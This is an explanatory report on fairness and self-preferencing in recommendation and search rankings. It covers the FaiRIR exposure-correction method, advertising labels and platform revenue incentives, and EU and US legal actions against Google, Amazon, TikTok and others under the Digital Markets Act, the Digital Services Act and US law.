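A similar problem arises in online shops, where a product can become prominent simply because the software lists it on the pages of popular products, while a better one remains almost invisible. *FaiRIR* (Dash, Chakraborty and colleagues, 2022) applied two common recommendation methods to Amazon reviews of 10,429 phones and accessories. The methods gave a quarter of the products three-quarters of the exposure, and ratings did not explain why. One wireless charger with an average of 1.2 stars got ten times the exposure that its rating would justify.

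To correct this, a shop first has to decide how much exposure each product should have. The paper uses

desired exposure of product i = β/N + (1 − β) × qᵢ/Q

N is the number of products, qᵢ is the average rating of product i, and Q is the sum of all the ratings. The shop divides a fraction β of the total exposure equally among the products and the rest in proportion to their ratings.

If four chargers have ratings of 5, 4, 4 and 3 stars and β is 0.2, their desired shares of exposure are 30%, 25%, 25% and 20%. If the three-star charger currently gets 40% because it appears on the page of a popular phone, it has twice its desired share.

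Dash and colleagues propose three corrections, which act at different stages. The first changes the software's internal description of each product, so that products with similar desired exposure count as more alike. The second leaves the descriptions alone but adjusts the formula that compares them. The third changes only the final choice of recommendations, so it can work even for someone who doesn't know how the shop's software calculates similarity:

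1. Give each product a quota of recommendations in line with its desired exposure. In a shop with 1,000 products and ten recommendations on each page, there are 10,000 places to fill, so a product with a desired share of 0.2% gets a quota of 20.
2. For each product page, rank the other products by similarity, and rank them again by how much of their quota remains.
3. Combine the two rankings and recommend the top ten.
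4. Subtract one from the quota of each recommended product, and drop any product that has used up its quota.

In one test, the corrections raised the share of items within 20% of their desired exposure from 11% to 98.9%. The paper reports that they often reduced the quality of the recommendations only slightly or not at all. But the researchers ran these tests on old ratings of phone accessories and films, and added a survey of paid online workers. They did not test the method on customers spending their own money, so its effect on sales is unknown.

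Using ratings to measure merit is a serious weakness for health products. In the Amazon audits, misleading vaccine products had higher ratings than products that opposed misinformation, so this formula would give the misleading ones more exposure. The method works with any target, so a shop could replace ratings with another measure, but it would then face the same decisions about accuracy as with stricter ranking for health searches.

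The formula also addresses sellers' complaints better than shoppers'. It would limit the prominence of an own-brand battery that took up far more than its share of recommendations, but fair exposure for sellers does not guarantee a better choice for buyers. In the model by Farronato and colleagues, moving Amazon's brands down slightly reduced consumer surplus.

Experiments on real shoppers have tested removing or adding whole groups of products, a cruder change than the rebalancing that FaiRIR proposes. Some hid Amazon's brands or search advertisements, and Flipkart varied the share of sponsored results.

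### Do clearer labels help?

Labels show shoppers why a product appears, without changing the ranking. They could clearly be better, since many Amazon customers don't realise that its product pages carry advertising, and most of Amazon's brands and exclusives in The Markup's searches had no disclosure label.

It is unclear whether labels change what people buy. Using a model fitted to shoppers' choices, Farronato and colleagues estimated that a "sponsored" label made a product less appealing, but they did not show the same product with and without a label. In the experiment with chatbots that sold books, a warning and labels helped people identify the promoted books but did not clearly reduce the share who chose one.

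In the search experiment, too, DuckDuckGo's panels with accurate information about the sources on the page had no significant effect on clicks to misinformation sites, while moving those sites down the page had a large effect. A product at the top of a page will probably keep most of its advantage after the shop labels it.

Own-brand labels have less predictable effects than advertising labels. Some shoppers trust Amazon and might buy more of its batteries if they knew who owned the brand, so a label could increase sales of Amazon's own products. None of these experiments tested that. The main argument for labels is that shoppers have a right to know who is selling, which holds even if sales don't fall.

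### Who would adopt a ranking that earns less?

These experiments measured clicks, time and enjoyment, but companies decide based on revenue. *Improving social media for democratic discourse* (Cheng, Farzmahdi and colleagues, 2026) argues that a design change is unlikely to last if it cuts the number of advertisements people see by too much. A company can reject a change that benefits society because it would lose even a small amount of revenue.

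Four of the five rankings in the Prosocial Ranking Challenge appeared to increase time on X, so X might gain from adopting one of them. Companies do not always know which ranking would earn them the most, and outside experiments can reveal options they have missed. Brady similarly argues in Kellogg Insight that pursuing short-term engagement is starting to bring diminishing returns as people spend less time on social media.

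The same evidence gives Facebook a reason not to adopt the redesigned ranking. Users spent 0.37 fewer minutes a day on Facebook, counting only desktop computers. If the loss on phones were similar or greater, Facebook would lose a great deal of advertising across hundreds of millions of users, in exchange for a change in political feelings that few of them would notice.

Members of the Prosocial Ranking Challenge team are building GreenEarth, an open-source recommender that would let people on Bluesky and related apps pick or create feeds of this kind. This would not require a large company's agreement. But the people who choose a calmer feed are probably not the heaviest consumers of hostile or unreliable content, so a voluntary system could work well for its users but do little about the wider problem.

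A platform with a different source of income might also choose a different ranking. Cheng and colleagues list public funding, donations, subscriptions, ownership by members, and open networks on which companies sell services. A subscription service wouldn't need to sell attention, but it can still mistake accurate predictions for satisfied customers, as in the model of streaming services. Public funding would raise the question of how much influence a government should have over what people read.

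For shops, the conflict is more direct, because a fairer ranking would take away places that they sell or fill with their own brands. In Yu's model, Amazon's revenue fell when organic results replaced advertisements. Amazon's own products became less prominent in its search results in 2023, but by then the company was under pressure from regulators. According to the University of Copenhagen, Burton's team thinks social media companies may also resist rankings that threaten their business, and suggests that regulation may be necessary.

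## What do laws and courts require of rankings and recommendations?

Companies have little reason to adopt a ranking that earns them less, so some governments now impose duties on them. The European Union has gone furthest. Its Digital Markets Act is meant to restrain favouritism, and its Digital Services Act is meant to deal with harmful content. The United States has no federal law like either, so its Federal Trade Commission (FTC) has to use general laws against monopolies and deception. Free-speech law also restricts what the FTC or Congress could do about false content.

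### The ban on self-preferencing

Under Article 6(5) of the Digital Markets Act, a gatekeeper may not treat its own services or products more favourably in ranking than similar ones from other companies. It must also rank on transparent, fair and non-discriminatory terms. The Act defines ranking by relative prominence as well as order, so a gatekeeper can break the rule by giving its own product a large picture or a special box, even if every link stays in the same place.

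On 23 July 2026, the European Commission decided that Google's parent company, Alphabet, was breaking this rule in Google Search. Rijo (2026), in *Google faces cease-and-desist orders on nine services in EU search decision*, sets out the three-part test that the Commission applied:

1. Alphabet offers a service that is distinct from the search engine, or additional to it, and shows it with the search results.
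2. Other companies offer similar services that also appear in the results.
3. Alphabet treats its own service more favourably.

Much of the dispute was about the first part. EU law describes a search engine as a service that lets people search, in principle, all websites. The Commission reasoned that a box on the results page becomes a separate service when users can filter and compare offers in it before buying or booking. For other kinds of search, it asked whether people could use the box for something other than searching, such as translating a phrase or playing solitaire. A box can also count as separate because of where its content comes from. Google's sports results, for example, come mainly from licensed data rather than from searching the web.

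Alphabet replied that search results can take any form, including direct answers, and that the Commission needed evidence of how users see these boxes. The Commission agreed that results can take any form, but it judged the purpose of each box by what people can do with the box, without surveying anyone.

It found that Google favoured nine of its own services: product listings, flights, trains, hotels and other lodging, local places, Google Maps, translations, sports results and games. In shopping searches, a rival comparison site could get an enhanced listing, but Google's own product unit also linked to a page with prices, ratings and delivery costs, and had a dedicated tab at the top of the results, which no rival had.

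The Commission did not have to show that the favouritism made anyone worse off. This makes the rule easier to enforce than ordinary competition law, but the decision therefore doesn't show whether users gain from a fairer ranking. In Farronato and colleagues' model of Amazon shoppers, demoting Amazon's own brands did not help the shoppers.

If the invented shop that ranked by expected revenue were a gatekeeper, the rule would probably cover its own-brand product, because the test depends on how a company treats its products, not on its reasons. The rule would not cover the sponsored product, which belonged to an outside seller. Franck and Peitz conclude that the Digital Markets Act constrains the design of recommender systems in several ways but does not regulate the power to steer users as such.

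### A small fine and a larger threat

According to the European Commission's *Commission fines Google €890 million for breaches of the Digital Markets Act* (2026), €460 million of the total was for search and €430 million was for restrictions on app developers in Google's app store.

The search fine was about 0.13% of Alphabet's 2025 turnover, while the legal maximum was 10%, or about €35.6 billion. Rijo explains that the Commission chose the amount partly because this was one of its first decisions under the Act.

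The order to stop puts more pressure on Alphabet than the fine does. Alphabet had 60 days from receiving the decision to comply. After that, the Commission could issue a further decision imposing penalties of up to 5% of average daily turnover for each day of delay. On the 2025 figures, that is nearly €49 million a day, so ten days at the maximum rate would cost more than the original fine. Alphabet could comply by displaying similar services as prominently as its own or by no longer displaying its own prominently. Google said in July that it was considering an appeal, but an appeal would not suspend the duty to comply.

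On the day of the decision, industry groups complained in CER's *Joint Industry Statement* (2026) that how compliance would work in practice was still unresolved. CER represents European railways, which compete with Google's train listings for travellers' attention. Google had already begun testing changes, and it introduced a new design in early September. *Google Rolls Out Redesigned Search Results Across The EEA* (Southern, 2026) reports that the design applies to searches for hotels, flights, transport and products throughout the European Economic Area (the EU, Iceland, Liechtenstein and Norway). Services such as Booking.com and Expedia can now appear before Google's own, according to *Google Search is being forced to change* (Mehta, 2026).

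Google told Reuters that its changes under the EU's Digital Markets Act were the "largest reduction in quality" in the history of its search engine (quoted in Schwartz (2026), *Google Says EU DMA Changes Resulted In Largest Reduction In Search Quality*). Stanciuc (2026) points out in *Google made EU search worse, and announced it* that all the figures behind this warning come from Google, which has an obvious interest in making the law look harmful. The claim may still be true for some users, since a box that shows prices immediately saves a click.

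The decision does not cover AI Overviews (the machine-written summaries above many search results) or AI Mode (Google's conversational search). The European Commission is still discussing with Google how the same principles should apply to them.

### How Google's earlier fix failed

In 2017, the Commission had already ordered Google under ordinary competition law to stop favouring its own shopping service. Google had shown its own price comparisons in a prominent box while its ranking algorithms pushed rival comparison sites down the page. It responded by letting rivals bid for places in the box and said this ended the abuse.

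PriceRunner, a Swedish price-comparison site that the payments company Klarna later bought, disagreed and sued in Stockholm in 2022. On 1 July 2026, the court decided that the abuse had continued after 2017. Wolters Kluwer's *Did Google's 2017 'fix' Actually Fix Anything?* gives the main reasons:

- The box was still, in substance, Google's own comparison service. Rivals that paid for places acted more like advertising agents for shops, and hardly anyone clicked on the links that led to them.
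- Google had made no material change to the algorithms that demoted rivals, as it confirmed itself.
- Unpaid traffic from Google to competing sites stayed low, while traffic through Google's box kept growing.

The last point relied on independent studies because Google declined to produce its own traffic figures. Google also pointed out that the Commission had not objected to its changes, but when the court asked, the Commission said it had never taken a position on whether the changes were sufficient.

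The damages were harder to calculate because nobody could say how many visitors PriceRunner would have had under a fair ranking. Google could have stopped the abuse in more than one lawful way, and the market changed a great deal over the period. The court therefore estimated the damages using the method of PriceRunner's expert with its own assumptions. It rejected part of the claim because PriceRunner had sued too late for its earliest losses in the United Kingdom and had not properly proved any losses after 2023.

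The Patent and Market Court ordered Google to pay PriceRunner about 14.3 billion Swedish kronor in damages before interest, or roughly €1.3 billion (*Google is to pay damages to PriceRunner*, 2026). PriceRunner had asked for around 64 billion kronor, so it won about 22% of its claim. Even so, the award is the largest in a Swedish competition case.

Both sides appealed, and the appeal court has agreed to hear the case. The hearing should start in November 2027 and finish by 11 February 2028 (Gräsberg, 2026, *Google och Pricerunner får prövningstillstånd*). PriceRunner wants the rest of the money, while Google argues that the lower court misunderstood the EU court's ruling on the 2017 decision.

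By then, twenty years will have passed since the abuse began in the United Kingdom in January 2008. Franck and Peitz argue that rankings are particularly difficult to police after the event, partly because companies adjust them continuously. The Digital Markets Act avoids part of this delay by setting the rule in advance, but the Commission still took 28 months after the duty began to find that Google had broken it.

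### Two American cases against Amazon

No US statute bans self-preferencing. The American Innovation and Choice Online Act would have banned it for the largest platforms, but the bill never became law after passing a Senate committee in 2022. The FTC has brought two cases over Amazon's marketplace and advertising, and without such a ban it has to prove in each that the company broke more general laws.

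| The FTC's allegation | Case | Does it concern the ranking? |
|---|---|---|
| Amazon buries sellers in its search results if they charge less on other sites | 2023 | Yes |
| Amazon ranks its own products above ones it knows to be better | 2023 | Yes |
| Amazon replaces relevant results with irrelevant advertisements | 2023 | Yes |
| Sellers have to buy Amazon's storage and delivery to qualify for Prime | 2023 | Indirectly, through the choice of default seller |
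| Amazon misled advertisers about its auctions and prices | 2026 | Mainly the price of a place |

The FTC and a group of states sued Amazon in September 2023, accusing it of illegally keeping a monopoly. A judge is due to hear the case in early 2027. One claim is that Amazon favors its own products. Another claim, that it demotes sellers who charge less elsewhere, could matter more to shoppers, because sellers who fear losing their place in Amazon's results have a reason to keep their prices up on every site. Amazon denies breaking the law.

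The FTC and 22 states filed the second case on 31 August 2026. They allege that Amazon made billions by manipulating what brands and sellers paid for advertisements (Selyukh, 2026, *The U.S. sues Amazon again*). If the allegation is true, advertisers lost money directly. Shoppers would lose only if sellers raised prices to cover the cost or if the auctions led to worse advertisements.

To follow the dispute, it helps to know how such an auction can work. Amazon uses a form of second-price auction that also takes account of how relevant each advertisement is. In a simplified version, the system multiplies each bid by a relevance score, and the winner pays the lowest bid that would still have won:

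- Seller A bids $2.00 a click and has a relevance of 0.5, which gives a score of 1.00.
- Seller B bids $1.20 and has a relevance of 0.8, which gives 0.96.
- A wins and pays 0.96 / 0.5 = $1.92.

If the two advertisements were equally relevant, A would pay only $1.20, the next-highest bid. If B's relevance were 0.9, B would win despite its lower bid. The numbers are invented, and Amazon's real formula is more complicated.

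Amazon (2026) replies that no advertiser ever pays more than its bid. That is true of A in the example, but A could still feel misled if it had understood that it would pay the next-highest bid, so the reply doesn't address the allegation about what Amazon told advertisers. Amazon also argues that advertisers adjust their bids to the sales they get, not to descriptions of the auction, so a misunderstanding would not have cost them anything.

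Amazon adds that the average cost of a click on its sponsored search results stayed flat from 2019 to 2024 after inflation, while the share of clicks that led to a sale grew by 24% between 2021 and 2025. It also says that about 92% of the advertisements it places did not have the highest bid, and that the complaint contains no evidence of higher consumer prices. These are the company's own figures, and the average cost of a click can stay flat while some advertisers pay more than they would have under the rules they thought applied.

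If the FTC wins the second case, advertising might become cheaper or its pricing clearer, but Amazon might still sell just as many ad slots on the page. The first case has more potential to change what shoppers see.

### Duties for feeds in the Digital Services Act

The EU's Digital Services Act requires all but the smallest online platforms to explain the main parameters of their recommender systems in their terms and conditions, including which criteria matter most and why. Platforms must also explain any options users have to change those parameters. The Act does not expressly require them to disclose numerical weights, so a platform could list likes, replies and watch time without publishing anything as detailed as X's code.

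Platforms with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU, including Facebook, Instagram, TikTok, X, YouTube and Amazon's shop, have stricter duties. They must offer at least one version of each recommender system that is not based on profiling, meaning the automated use of personal data to predict what someone is like or wants. A chronological feed or a list of what is popular in the user's country can satisfy this requirement.

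In October 2025, an Amsterdam court ordered Meta to let Dutch users of Facebook and Instagram keep their choice of a feed without profiling, because the apps kept returning them to the default feed, which used profiling. The digital rights group Bits of Freedom had brought the case, and Meta appealed.

A feed without profiling gives people more control, but there is little reason to expect it to protect them from misinformation. In the 2020 experiment on Facebook, a chronological feed contained more content from untrustworthy sources than the ranked feed.

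The very large platforms must also assess "systemic risks" every year and take reasonable, proportionate and effective measures against them. These risks include the spread of illegal content and harm to elections, public health, children, and people's physical and mental well-being. The Act does not make false statements illegal, but if a platform's recommender might spread vaccine misinformation widely enough to damage public health, the platform must assess that risk and act on it while respecting freedom of expression. It can choose the method, such as demotion, labels or a different ranking. Breaches can lead to fines of up to 6% of worldwide turnover.

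### The finding against TikTok

On 6 November 2026, the European Commission took the preliminary view that TikTok had neither properly assessed nor reduced the risks of its For You feed. *Commission preliminarily finds TikTok’s ‘For You’ feed in breach* describes a "rabbit hole effect" in which someone who watches videos about sadness, isolation or body image gets more and more of them. The finding concerns mental health rather than misinformation. TikTok disputes it, and the Commission has yet to make a final decision.

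Repeated exposure to similar videos may harm people even if each video is harmless and within TikTok's rules, so removing rule-breaking videos would not solve the problem. Isola (2026), in *Can the EU Make TikTok Take Responsibility for Its Rabbit Holes?*, examined how TikTok's 2025 risk assessment dealt with this. TikTok acknowledged that repeated exposure could harm people and said that its software breaks up runs of similar videos, but it did not say how much repetition the software allows. It also gave one rating to a broad category of risks that included dangerous challenges and excessive use, rating the danger "medium-high" before its safeguards and "medium" after them.

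The evidence for that improvement included the number of videos TikTok had removed for breaking its rules on suicide, self-harm and dangerous challenges. That number doesn't measure the safeguard, which applies to videos that TikTok leaves up. Isola argues that effectiveness should mean that users get one potentially harmful recommendation after another less often and for less time. TikTok reported how many people used its tools for controlling the feed, but not whether the tools had this effect.

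The same test could apply to false content. A platform could report how many users who watch one anti-vaccine video are shown five more within an hour, before and after a change to the ranking. However, the Commission would need evidence that such sequences occur, and the TikTok audit by Pecher and colleagues found that exposure to false content grew for the flat earth but not for vaccines.

### Where the disinformation cases stand

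The Commission has opened three investigations under the Digital Services Act that deal partly with disinformation, meaning falsehoods that people spread deliberately:

- **X, December 2023:** how it deals with illegal content and information manipulation, including whether Community Notes work.
- **Meta, April 2024:** deceptive advertising and disinformation on Facebook and Instagram, and the demotion of political content.
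- **TikTok, December 2024:** whether people could manipulate its recommender during elections. The Commission opened this case after a Romanian court had annulled the first round of the country's presidential election.

The case against X was the furthest advanced. In December 2025, the Commission fined X €120 million for misleading blue checkmarks, a poor archive of advertisements and obstacles to researchers who wanted data. The fine did not concern the spread of false content. In January 2026, the Commission extended its investigation of X's recommender systems to include the switch to a ranking based on Grok. At that point, none of the three investigations had led to a final decision on disinformation.

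Disinformation cases are harder for the Commission than the one against Google. There, it could compare a Google box at the top of a page with a rival's listing. To show that a platform handles disinformation badly, it must prove that the recommender creates or worsens a serious risk and that the platform's response was inadequate, without turning the case into a ruling on which opinions people may see. Platforms can also cite experiments in which removing untrustworthy sources changed no measured beliefs to argue that the risk is smaller than critics think.

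### Limits on similar rules in the United States

Most misinformation is legal in the United States. In *United States v. Alvarez* (2012), a case about a man who lied about winning a medal, the Supreme Court refused to treat false statements as a general exception to the First Amendment. The government can still punish particular kinds of falsehood, such as fraud, defamation and misleading advertising. A seller that advertises a supplement as a cure for cancer is therefore easier to punish than an author who recommends the same supplement in a book.

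The First Amendment also protects much of what platforms do with other people's posts. In *Moody v. NetChoice* (2024), which concerned Texas and Florida laws restricting content moderation, a majority of the Supreme Court reasoned that a platform expresses itself when it selects and arranges posts according to its own standards. A law that ordered Facebook to rank false posts lower would probably face the same objection. The majority left open whether the protection extends to feeds that respond only to users' behaviour, though many feeds also apply the platform's own standards.

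Laws that regulate how feeds are designed may be more likely to survive in court than laws that regulate whether posts are true. In September 2025, a federal appeals court let California go ahead with most of a law that restricts personalised feeds for children without their parents' consent. The court was ruling on an early challenge and did not decide that the law was valid in every case. Such a law doesn't require anyone to decide which posts are false, but for the same reason it may do little about misinformation.

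Section 230 of the Communications Decency Act of 1996 limits lawsuits against platforms for harm by barring courts from treating a platform as the publisher of something a user posted. In *Gonzalez v. Google* (2023), the Supreme Court left open whether this covers the platform's decision to recommend the post, and lower courts have since disagreed. *Anderson v. TikTok* (2024) concerned a ten-year-old girl who died after TikTok had recommended videos of a "blackout challenge" to her. An appeals court allowed part of the lawsuit because it considered the recommendations TikTok's own speech. In *M.P. v. Meta* (2025), another appeals court held that Section 230 blocked claims over Facebook's ranking of racist content.

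A platform's argument for First Amendment protection can weaken its argument for protection under Section 230. If a recommendation is the platform's own expression, the First Amendment may protect it from regulation, but Section 230 is less likely to protect the platform from lawsuits. If the recommendation merely passes on what users have posted, Section 230 is more likely to apply and the First Amendment is less likely to. Platforms therefore have an interest in describing their recommendations differently from case to case.

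Repealing Section 230 would not make platforms liable for every falsehood they recommend, because a person who sues still needs a valid legal claim. In *Winter v. G.P. Putnam's Sons* (1991), two people needed liver transplants after they relied on a mushroom encyclopedia and ate a poisonous species. The court ruled that the publisher had no duty to check the book's accuracy. Someone poisoned after following a machine-written foraging guide that Amazon recommended could face a similar obstacle in suing Amazon.

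The Constitution also limits informal pressure from officials. The Supreme Court confirmed in *NRA v. Vullo* (2024) that officials may try to persuade companies but may not coerce them into suppressing speech. The argument over Amazon's treatment of anti-vaccine books in 2021 is largely about whether the White House tried to persuade the company or coerced it.

### Have any of these rules changed a ranking?

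The clearest measured change is still the drop in the ranking of Amazon's own products that Waldfogel recorded in October 2023. It came before the duty in the Digital Markets Act took effect, and the FTC's new lawsuit may have contributed as much as the approaching EU deadline.

Google changed the appearance of its shopping results in response to the 2017 order, but the Stockholm court found that rivals' unpaid traffic did not recover. An auditor who checked only whether rivals appeared in the shopping box would have seen an improvement. To tell whether the order had worked, the auditor also needed to examine the demotion algorithms and count visits to rivals' sites.

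The redesign of September 2026 changed what users see only in the European Economic Area. This gives researchers a better opportunity than Waldfogel had, because they can compare Europe with countries where Google kept its old design. Suppose rival hotel sites' share of clicks rose from 20% to 26% in Europe and from 20% to 22% elsewhere. The rise elsewhere would suggest that Europe's share would have risen by about two points anyway, so the redesign probably added about four. Researchers could also test Google's claim that users are worse off by recording what people paid and how long they searched.

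There is no comparable measurement for misinformation. The Digital Services Act has led to risk assessments, new feed options and a fine for X, but there is no public evidence that it has made any recommender show Europeans less false content. Since October 2025, approved researchers have been able to request internal data from the largest platforms under the Act. If they can obtain records of what users saw before and after a change, they could measure directly whether users now see less false content, instead of relying on automated accounts or the platforms' own claims of success.
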